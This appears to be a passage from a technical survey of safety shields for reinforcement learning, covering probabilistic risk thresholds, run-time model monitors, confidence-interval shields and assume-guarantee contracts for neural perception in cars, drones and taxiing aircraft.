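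Updating the shield at every step would let the agent make the choice immediately. Heck and colleagues show that this loses the guarantee, even though each shield along the way is safe. If the agent follows the policy that is reckless on both sides and the system goes left, the algorithm checks whether the shield can allow a reckless choice on the left. It can, since the risk would be 0.5, so the agent makes the choice at once. If the system had gone right, the algorithm would have started from the same strict shield and allowed the reckless choice there by the same calculation. The agent can be reckless wherever it ends up, so the total risk is 1.

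Updating between episodes avoids this because the rules for both sides are fixed before the episode randomly goes left or right. If the first episode goes left, the shield makes the agent act carefully, then permits reckless actions on the left from the second episode on. When a later episode goes right, the shield can't permit any more risk, so the total risk of each episode stays at or below 0.5.

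### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulations. The first is a 5-by-3 corridor with some slippery squares and a pit to avoid. In the second, a power manager has to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. In the other two, drones make deliveries on 13-by-8 and 21-by-15 grids, with obstacles and a zone where they can crash into other drones. The largest model has about 87,000 states.

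Each simulation had three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random. The comparison included the absolute shield and an additive version of the δ-shield. The original δ-shield was not useful here because every model had a policy with zero risk. When *L*(*s*) is zero, the formula allows only zero-risk actions for any positive *δ*.

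The table gives some of the results for the greedy agent. Each "allowed" figure is the average share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task and threshold | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% allowed | Risk 0.000, 2% allowed | Risk 0.100, 20% allowed |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% allowed | Risk 0.479, 100% allowed | Risk 0.047, 84% allowed |
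| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% allowed | Risk 0.240, 100% allowed | Risk 0.160, 54% allowed |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% allowed | Risk 0.139, 92% allowed | Risk 0.197, 73% allowed |

In power management, the additive shield allowed every choice, and the risk was almost ten times the threshold. The online shield kept the risk within the threshold and still allowed 84 percent of the choices. The additive shield often behaved either like the absolute shield or like no shield, much as the δ-shield in the three-leg flight allowed both shortcuts or neither.

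In the larger drone task, however, the additive shield stayed within the threshold and allowed more than the online shield. It isn't guaranteed to stay within the threshold, and with the random agent and a threshold of 0.05, the risk in the same task reached 0.101. An engineer would have to test it with each agent, and again whenever the agent changed.

The safe shields sometimes allowed no more of the agent's choices than the absolute shield did. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.05, the online shield allowed only 2 percent of the greedy agent's choices. With the random agent in the smaller drone task, it allowed 72 percent at every threshold. This may be because a random agent seldom repeats a whole sequence of moves, so a shield that learns from complete histories rarely encounters a situation it has already recorded.

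The simpler shields based on optimism and pessimism did poorly. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the absolute shield allowed in every test. The optimistic one let the greedy agent reach a risk of 0.586 in the larger drone task, where the threshold was 0.2.

Heck and colleagues also tried a safe shield that decides only from the present state. It needs less data because one decision covers every path to that state. For the random agent in power management, with a threshold of 0.05, it allowed 99 percent of choices, compared with 84 percent for a shield built from a log of full histories. But for the greedy agent in the corridor, with a threshold of 0.1, it allowed only 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for the history-based shield. In any given state, a shield without memory has to make the same decision whether or not the agent has already taken risks.

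In most cases, a shield built from a log came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second in the main tests, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield. It slowed as episodes grew longer because it had longer histories to compare, but with episodes of 200 steps, the slowest case still took less than 4 milliseconds per decision. The gap in memory use was larger, with the online shield using 72 to 432 megabytes and the absolute shield at most about 10. These requirements are modest for a desktop computer, but the models were small, and memory use can grow in proportion to the number of recorded choices.

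### Agents that declare their risks in advance

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. The agent can supply the missing information by also giving the shield its planned level of risk for each possible path.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that requires such a declaration. The agent begins with a risk budget equal to the threshold. With each action, it must assign a budget to every state that might come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

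In the model with two sides, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To be reckless on the left, it must assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. If the system then goes right, the agent has no budget and must be careful. To be reckless on both sides, the agent would have to assign 1 to each, and the shield rejects that declaration before the system goes either way.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained behind this shield stays within the threshold, and that the best safe policy remains available if the shield uses the exact least achievable risks. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the method to models whose probabilities are known only within a range (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They describe their shield as sound and optimal, meaning that it admits all safe policies and no others. This doesn't contradict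 Heck and colleagues, because the shield admits a safe policy only if it comes with a suitable declaration.

However, the shield no longer works with unmodified agents. The agent's output must include the declarations, and the agent must learn to divide its budget as well as do its task. In the 2025 experiments, which included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded agents stayed within their thresholds throughout training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. In two tasks that involved getting past lava, they learned much more slowly, partly because the unshielded agent could head straight for the goal while the shielded ones had to find a safer way.

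Another approach fixes a risk allowance for each step in advance. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) lets the learned policy act only if the fallback could then keep the remaining risk below that step's allowance. The proof adds up the allowances, so the total risk stays within the threshold if their sum is no larger than the threshold. This approach needs no declaration, but it can be very strict over a long run. For example, a threshold of 5 percent spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows only 0.005 percent per step.

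*ProSh* (2025) also gives the agent a budget but needs no model of the environment. A neural network, trained along with the agent, estimates the future cost of each action, and the shield adjusts the agent's action probabilities to keep the expected cost within the budget. If the estimate is off by at most Δ, the shield guarantees that the agent exceeds the budget by at most *γ*Δ/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight given to a cost one step later. With a typical *γ* of 0.99, this bound is 99Δ. The error shrinks to zero in small problems where the agent can try every action in every state often enough, but proving this for neural networks requires much stronger assumptions about training.

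## What happens when the shield's model is wrong or has to be learned?

A shield's proof covers only environments that fit its model. Suppose the pipe that fills the water tank delivers 3 litres per second instead of the 1 to 2 the engineer assumed. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. If nobody draws water, the level reaches 96 litres after one second and 99 after two, and exceeds the tank's 100-litre limit after three.

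The shield makes the error worse when it responds to the first unexpected reading. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a rise of 3 litres in one second moves the safety game to the "paradise" state, after which the shield allows every action. If the agent opens the valve at 50 litres, the tank holds 53 litres a second later and the shield stops restricting the agent. If the agent then leaves the valve open, the tank overflows 16 seconds later, although closing the valve a few seconds before that would have prevented the overflow.

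The error can also stay hidden for a while. When people draw 1 litre per second, the level rises by only 2 litres per second, which fits the abstraction.

The paradise state is there because, if impossible observations counted as losses, the environment could win every game by making an impossible move, and no state would be recoverable. An engineer can instead widen the model. Allowing for 3 litres per second lowers the highest level at which the valve may be opened from 93 litres to 90. But a model wide enough to cover every conceivable fault would leave the agent very little freedom, so researchers have looked for ways to check the model or learn it from data.

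### Checking whether the model still holds

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, assume that any model of a physical system deviates from the real world, and that proofs about the model apply to the system only while the system fits the model. Their tool therefore derives run-time checks from the proof. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two such checks. A *controller monitor* checks proposed actions, as a shield does. A *model monitor* checks whether the model allows the change in state observed after an action. For the tank with its valve open, the model monitor would check that the level rose by between 0 and 2 litres. If it rose by 3 litres, the monitor would raise an alarm, and the system could close the valve instead of allowing every action.

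The model monitor raises an alarm only after the system's behaviour has departed from the model, which may be too late. When the car approaches the cliff on ice at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, instead of the modelled 5. The monitor can't detect this error until the car brakes. The wrapper first brakes 45 metres from the edge, and a second later the car is travelling at 18 metres per second instead of 15, so the monitor raises the alarm. By then the car is 26 metres from the edge and needs 81 metres to stop.

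The system also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, *justified speculative control*, combines the two monitors. While the model fits, the agent may take only verified actions. After a mismatch, the proof no longer supports those actions, so the agent may try others, but no safety guarantee applies.

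A mistake in translating the proved formula into code would make a monitor unreliable. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses three theorem provers to produce controllers and monitors whose executable code is verified. The researchers ran the result on ordinary robot hardware. The system's safety then depends on whether the physical model matches reality, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

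A single observation can refute a model that lists what is possible, but not one that gives probabilities. If the model puts the chance of weak braking at 10 percent, one weak stop does not show that the model is wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), which studies how to detect at run time that a model does not match the system, notes that two earlier monitors handle only deterministic systems, in which each action has one outcome.

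### Keeping several models and discarding the wrong ones

Fulton and Platzer start with a set of models instead of relying on one. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every model in the set. After each step, the system discards any model that is inconsistent with what happened.

Suppose the car has one model for a dry road and one for an icy road, with the braking rates above. At 20 metres per second, it must stay at least 100 metres from the edge to be able to stop in time under either model. At 150 metres, it brakes for one second as a test. If its speed falls to 15, the system discards the icy model, and the car now needs only 22.5 metres to stop. If its speed falls to 18, the car needs 81 metres and still has 131, so testing this early is safe on either road.

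The safety theorem replaces the assumption that the model is correct with the assumption that at least one model in the set is. The correct model is consistent with every observation, so the system never discards it, and the agent takes only actions that are safe according to it. An agent that deliberately chooses informative actions will also eventually discard all the wrong models, provided that each wrong model can be refuted by a safe test in every state.

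Fulton and Platzer tested an agent with several models on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor that changed between episodes. The agent had no safety violations over 1,000 training episodes. It had 204 fewer crashes than an agent using justified speculative control and earned more reward.

### Proofs that leave room for measured numbers

A list of models is awkward when the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the strength of a brake. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, write the safety proof with a symbol in place of the unknown value. The proof holds for any value within certain bounds, and the system tightens the bounds as it takes measurements, without anyone having to redo the proof.

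One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by an unknown amount. In a simplified version, full braking should slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, but an unknown disturbance, such as a downhill slope, can reduce that by up to 0.5. At 20 metres per second, the shield must therefore allow 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres for stopping.

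Suppose the train then measures the push 25 times and gets an average of 0.1. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An upper bound that is wrong with probability at most ε is

average + *z* × 0.1/√25

where *z* depends on ε and is 4.75 for a one-in-a-million chance of error. The bound comes to 0.195, so the brakes are sure to deliver at least 0.805, and the stopping distance falls to 248 metres. With a single measurement of 0.1, the bound would have been 0.575. That is worse than the original 0.5, so the shield would have kept the old value.

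Each such estimate uses part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the engineer accepts. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the train can keep running safely with the ones it has. A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. A bad decision makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

The learned policy must not see the measured values when it makes these decisions. Otherwise it could take 25 readings and keep only the one most favourable to fast driving, which would invalidate the probability calculation. Feng and colleagues compare this to *p*-hacking, where a researcher repeats analyses until one gives the desired result. The system must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle either. Earlier readings may have influenced where the train is now, so reusing them could also invalidate the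 calculation.

Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget if the equations have the right form, the initial bounds are true and the sensor noise follows the stated distribution. They tested the method in simulations and averaged the results over three training runs. The table compares agents with no shield, with a shield whose bounds never change, and with the adaptive shield.

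| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, adaptive | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed. In the river task, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is, so a shield with fixed bounds can never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

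### From a confidence interval to a safe action

Shields that cap the probability of harm need a probability for every uncertain transition. The easy way to estimate these is to count how often each outcome occurs in a sample and treat the observed share as the true probability. The robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026 instead uses a *confidence interval* for each probability, a range calculated to contain the true value in all but a small share of cases. The shield then plans for the worst values in these ranges.

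In the earlier example of the drone flying past a building, the probability that a gust pushes it into the wall may be unknown. The further risk after the building is still 0.02, and the threshold is 0.1. The engineers use a wind gauge to count how often a dangerous gust occurs in the time the drone takes to pass. If the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the engineers want to be 95 percent confident in all of them together, each confidence interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005.

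If *u* is the upper end of the interval for the gust's probability, the worst-case risk of flying past is *u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.02. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, for samples of three sizes.

| Observations | Gusts | Upper end of interval | Worst-case risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.197 | 0.213 | Block |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.084 | 0.102 | Block |
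| 10,000 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.078 | Allow |

A shield that used the observed share of gusts would calculate a risk of 0.069 in all three cases and let the drone fly. This is unwise with only 100 observations, because if the true probability of a gust were 0.1, the total risk would be 0.118, yet about one in 17 samples of 100 would contain five gusts or fewer. With 1,000 probabilities to estimate, errors of this size are almost certain somewhere in the model.

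For whole missions, the shield uses the risk budgets described in the previous section, but calculates the average budget under the worst probabilities in the intervals. This keeps the risk within the 10 percent threshold as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals. With 95 percent confidence that they do, the chance of a crash on a mission is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 percent. The missions are not independent, though, because a wrong interval affects every drone that uses the shield.

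Sampling cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. After 1,000 observations without a certain kind of gust, the probability of such a gust could still be as high as 1 percent at this level of confidence. The engineers must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome, so that a large enough sample would almost certainly include each one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on simulated media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield based on observed frequencies earned high rewards but often broke the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the threshold throughout, and with more data their rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. With too little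 data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per training run, too few to measure small risks accurately, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than these tests.

### Learning the model while acting

Those experiments took their samples from a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. An agent that must learn in the real world has to take risks to find out how large they are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, studies this case for an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent records what happens as it trains, and every 1,000 episodes the system recalculates the intervals and the shield.

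Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield, which plans for the best values in the intervals, allows it. The robust shield can stop the agent from learning, even though it seems safer. An action the agent has never tried has a very wide interval, so the robust shield blocks it, and the agent never collects the data that might show that the action is harmless.

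To address this, the method has the agent ignore the shield with probability 0.05 at each step and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This removes any guarantee during training. The default way of calculating intervals also has no statistical guarantee, because the version with one needs more data.

In one task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. Without a shield, its final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.35. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in 3.9 percent and earned 8.27. With a shield built with the true probabilities, it was unsafe in 4.5 percent and earned 19.86, so the adaptive shield gave up more than half of the reward available at about the same level of safety.

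In a task where the agent avoids another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 percent. The agent had found a tolerable route early and collected a lot of data about it. Because the robust shield plans for the worst case, the alternatives looked riskier for lack of data, even where they may have been safer. The shield therefore kept the agent on the route it had found, which led to a less safe policy.

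The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know which transitions are possible. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds the shield's abstraction from the agent's experience. The safety guarantee holds only in the limit, once the agent has tried every available action and its episodes have been long enough to cover all the states. Until then, the abstraction may be missing a transition that causes an accident.

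### Testing a safe set on fresh data

Another way to learn safely is to start inside a small region already known to be safe and enlarge it. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for a given number of steps with high probability. This is a probabilistic version of the set of recoverable states. The shield allows actions that keep the system in the set, and the agent's experience shows whether the set could be larger.

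Using the same data to choose a larger set and to test it is a mistake. Suppose an algorithm considers 100 candidate sets, all unsafe, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. About five will pass, and if the algorithm picks the largest set that passes, it will choose an unsafe one.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to grow the set and a second, independent one to certify it. The second dataset must come from a policy fixed in advance, and the learner may not train on that data. At a 95 percent confidence level, the certification test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe set. Every later enlargement needs fresh data and another test. After 20 independent tests at this level, the chance of having accepted at least one unsafe set could be as high as 64 percent.

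The method assumes a safe starting set and a *linear MDP*, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. If the features leave out something that matters, more data will not correct the error.

In the experiment, a car in a valley had to build up momentum to climb a hill without exceeding limits on its position and speed. Hashimoto and colleagues trained two kinds of learning agent, a neural network and a simpler one, 30 times each. The shield raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to all 30 for both agents. It also raised the number of runs in which the neural network reached the goal from 23 to 28, but lowered that number from 23 to 20 for the simpler agent, perhaps because it blocked some of the fast swings that the climb requires. The experiment shows that the shield can work in a problem with two variables and three actions.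 It doesn't show that the stated confidence level is accurate, because the width of the confidence bounds was set by tuning rather than from the theory.

### When the environment changes after the data were collected

All these statistical guarantees apply only to the environment that produced the data. Suppose the engineers made their 10,000 wind observations in summer, and in winter the probability of a dangerous gust rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The true risk of flying past the building is now 0.167, but the shield still calculates a risk of at most 0.078 and allows the flight. The 95 percent confidence level covers only random sampling error, not changes in the environment.

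New data corrects the interval only slowly if the shield gives old and new observations equal weight, because the large summer sample that made the interval narrow still outweighs the winter data. After 1,000 winter observations with 150 gusts, the combined record has 650 gusts in 11,000 observations. The upper end of the interval is 0.069 and the worst-case risk is 0.087, so the shield still lets the drone fly.

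The engineers could use only recent data, but a small sample gives a wide interval and therefore a strict shield. They could also monitor for a change, but detecting one takes time when the model is probabilistic. In 20 winter observations they should expect three gusts. Even at the summer rate, three or more would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the engineers could not yet be confident that the rate had changed.

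The adaptive shield of August 2026 assumes that the environment stays the same. Discarding refuted models has a similar weakness. Once the car has ruled out ice, it no longer allows for ice, even if the road freezes further on. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever the agent moves to a new part of its task, such as from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing. This works if the engineers know when conditions may change. Feng and colleagues likewise reset the bounds at the start of each episode and grant a new safety budget. The budgets add up, so 10,000 episodes, each with a budget of one in ten million, have a total risk of up to one in a thousand.

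Feng and colleagues also have a method for conditions that change gradually. In one version of the train example, the slope of the track changes by no more than a fixed amount per metre. The shield loosens its bound on the slope by that amount for every metre the train travels after a measurement. With a reading from 10 metres back, the shield can still assume a fairly short stopping distance, but a reading from a kilometre back may be no better than the original worst case. The same approach could work for changes over time, such as brake wear, if engineers can justify a limit on its rate. If the brake failed suddenly, it would exceed that limit and the guarantee would no longer apply.

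## How do contracts divide a safety proof around a learned perception module?

The proofs so far treat the car's distance from the edge as known. In many machines, a neural network estimates such distances from camera images, and nobody can verify its answer for every possible image. Engineers can still prove the car safe by using *assume-guarantee contracts* to divide the argument between the camera and the brakes.

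### The braking car with a camera

Each contract consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour.

At 20 metres per second, the car's learned controller had to give up control 27.8 metres from the edge. If its camera module may overstate the distance by up to 3 metres, the true distance is at least 27.8 metres when the module reports 30.8. A fallback that takes over at that reading is therefore in time. The threshold rises by 3 metres at every other speed too.

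| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | It is daylight and the lens is clean | The reported distance exceeds the true distance by at most 3 metres |
| Braking system | The reported distance exceeds the true distance by at most 3 metres, the brakes and speedometer work as modelled, and the car starts in a recoverable state | The car never goes over the edge |

The camera module guarantees the 3-metre bound, and the braking system assumes it. The braking proof therefore doesn't have to cover images or neural networks, and whoever examines the camera module doesn't have to consider the brakes. The contract doesn't limit how much the module can underestimate the distance, because an underestimate only makes the car brake early.

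A component *satisfies* its contract if, in every run, either the assumption is false or the guarantee holds. If the camera module's contract assumes daylight, the module satisfies it at night no matter what it reports, so the contract doesn't protect the car then.

One contract *refines* another if its assumption is the same or weaker and its guarantee is the same or stronger. A contract that limits the error to 2 metres in daylight and at dusk refines the one in the table. Any module that satisfies this contract also satisfies the original, so the braking proof still applies.

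*Composition* combines the contracts of two components into one contract for the whole system. The composed contract holds exactly when both component contracts hold. In the car example, it guarantees that the car never goes over the edge, assuming daylight, a clean lens, working brakes and speedometer, and a recoverable start. The camera module's contract guarantees the 3-metre bound, so the composed contract no longer has to assume it.

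### The basic rule

Pnueli formulated assume-guarantee reasoning as a way to check large systems one component at a time, according to *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component *M* and satisfies *A* also satisfies *P*. The simplest rule is:

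If ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩

For the car, *M*₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, *M*₂ is the camera and its network, *A* is the error bound, and *P* is the safety property. "True" means no assumption is needed, and *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ means *M*₁ and *M*₂ running together.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule by contradiction. Suppose the combined system had a run that violated *P*. The camera's part in that run is a behavior of *M*₂, so *A* allows it. But then *M*₁ would violate *P* in an environment that satisfies *A*, which the first premise rules out.

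The rule is also complete, meaning that if the whole system is safe, this can be proved with the rule and some suitable assumption. One such assumption is a full description of what *M*₂ does. For a neural network, that description would be as hard to analyse as the network itself, so engineers need a simpler assumption that is still strong enough to prove safety.

### When two components rely on each other

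The basic rule doesn't support circular reasoning, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes, but real components often rely on each other. For example, a camera module may be accurate only below 25 metres per second because images blur at higher speeds, while the speed controller can stay below that speed only if the camera's estimates are accurate.

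If each component's assumption is the other's guarantee, the argument can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and each car's contract requires it to go eventually if the other eventually goes. If both wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both cars satisfy their contracts. An engineer who used each car's guarantee to establish the other car's assumption would wrongly conclude that both cars go.

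For safety properties, circular reasoning is sound if the dependence runs forward in time. Suppose the car starts below the speed limit, and the two contracts say:

- The camera's estimate is accurate at each step if the speed has been below the limit up to and including that step.
- The speed is below the limit at each step if all estimates at earlier steps were accurate.

If either guarantee failed, there would be a first step at which that happened. All earlier estimates would have been accurate, so the speed would still be below the limit at that step. The estimate would then be accurate too, so neither guarantee could have failed. The proof needs the delay in the second contract, because without it both guarantees could fail at the same step, and each failure would make the other component's assumption false.

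*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this use of induction over time to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. The induction doesn't carry over directly to liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, because there is no first moment at which they fail. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes special rules for liveness properties, including Stark's for those that don't depend on each other in a circle and McMillan's for those that do.

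### Proving the network's side directly

Engineers can prove the braking system's side of the contract with the methods from earlier sections, but the network's side is harder to prove. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed proving the network's side for small regions of inputs. An algorithm groups training examples that are close together and have the same correct label. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives that label to every input within a certain distance of the group's centre.

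They applied this to a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks each take five numbers as input and have 300 hidden nodes. The tool proved 125 regions completely safe. In another 52, it proved that the network never gives one particular wrong answer.

This is the strongest kind of evidence because it covers every input in a region, but the system still needs a run-time guard to detect inputs outside that region and trigger a fail-safe action. The method is also hard to extend to cameras. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and according to the 2023 paper, current tools can verify only networks of modest size. Researchers therefore either enforce the assumption at run time or measure how often it holds.

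### Finding the weakest assumption: an aircraft on a taxiway

In the 2023 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate how wrong a network may be before the system becomes unsafe, without analysing the network. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

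The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), which gives nine possible estimates. With perfect estimates, the model aircraft never breaks a limit. The algorithm then lets the network output any of the nine at any time, and finds the dangerous sequences:

1. It marks every state in which the aircraft has broken a limit.
2. It works backwards and marks each state from which the aircraft's next movement leads to a marked state, because perception cannot prevent that movement.
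3. It groups the states that the same sequence of observed events could lead to, and marks the whole group if any state in it is marked.
4. It removes everything marked. The sequences that remain make up the *weakest assumption*.

"Weakest" means that the assumption rules out no more than safety requires. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe exactly when the camera and network satisfy this assumption. The result applies to a network of any size because the calculation uses only the controller and the aircraft's movement.

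If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, it has to turn left immediately. Three of the nine estimates make the controller do that: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network is allowed to output any of these, although only the last is correct. The researchers' industry partner uses statements like this to help write requirements for the network.

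If a network may not meet the assumption, engineers can still guarantee safety by turning the assumption into a monitor. The assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which may not be available while the aircraft is moving. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter version that refers only to the sequence of estimates. The monitor checks each new estimate against this version and aborts if the estimate isn't allowed.

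A monitor can do this without observing the true position because, in the model, each command moves the aircraft in a fixed way. Given a known starting point, the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the aircraft's position. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the network outputs, but only if the aircraft moves exactly as modelled. If a slippery surface carried it one zone to the side, the monitor would be using the wrong position. The system also needs a safe way to abort, such as stopping.

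The monitor stays small as the model becomes more detailed. In the coarsest model, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions, and so 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft. Computing that monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then used 11,108 images to measure how often the network made each kind of error, and put the frequencies into a probabilistic model. In one version of the model, the network had a 68 percent chance of reporting an aircraft in the left-hand zone as central. The monitored aircraft never broke a limit, but the probability that the monitor would abort approached 1 as runs got longer, more slowly with a more accurate network. The method gives strong evidence of safety, but an aircraft with a poor network may rarely finish taxiing.

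### How dangerous is a network that breaks its contract?

A contract specifies what the network must do for the system to be safe, but not how likely an accident is if the network fails to do it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculated this likelihood for the taxiing system without a monitor. They measured TaxiNet's errors separately in bright and dark images. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones.

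The table shows the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line during two periods of 20 steps. These values apply when the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

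Pooling all the images would give a risk estimate of about 31 percent, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A contract for this network should therefore include lighting conditions in its assumption.

Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for longer journeys by induction over time. Suppose that if a period starts under a certain condition, the probability of an error in that period is at most *ε*, and that if no error occurs, the next period starts under the same condition. Then the probability of an error within *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. This bound holds for any sequence of light and dark periods if the premise holds for both kinds. With *ε* at 1 percent, the bound for 20 periods is about 18 percent.

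### Perception contracts: bounding the errors of a given vision system

The weakest assumption covers every possible network, including one that is arbitrarily wrong. A *perception contract* instead describes the errors of one existing vision system. For each true state, it gives a set of estimates that the system might return. For a car 30 metres from the edge, the set might be all distances from 27 to 33 metres. The contract has to meet two conditions, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call conformance and correctness:

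- *Conformance*: within a chosen region of states and range of conditions, the vision system's estimate always falls in the set.
- *Correctness*: the whole system is safe even if perception returns the worst estimate in the set each time.

Large sets make conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. The region must also include every state the system can reach, although the proof is supposed to establish what those states are. Li and colleagues address this apparent circularity by explaining that a very rough overestimate of the region is enough to start with, and that one can then use the contract to prove a much tighter limit.

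The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up, and must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The simulation uses the real perception software, which finds known points on the runway in each image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The conditions that vary are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

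The algorithm samples states and conditions, runs the vision system on them and fits a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach under that contract. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes the conditions with the largest errors and tries again. If all the reachable states at some moment lie outside the boxes, it reports a counterexample.

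After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of conditions in which the computed flight paths stayed inside the boxes. It excluded, for example, normal light with the sun at an angle where glare hid the runway markings, but allowed dimmer light with the sun at the same angle. In eight of ten simulated landings under excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it failed.

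The correctness half of this argument is a proof, but sampling supplies the conformance half. If a share *p̂* of *n* samples conforms, the true share is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no lower than

*p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Li and colleagues wanted to be 99.9 percent sure that at least 90 percent of estimates conform. With a margin of 1 percentage point, this takes about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, of which 92.4 percent conformed.

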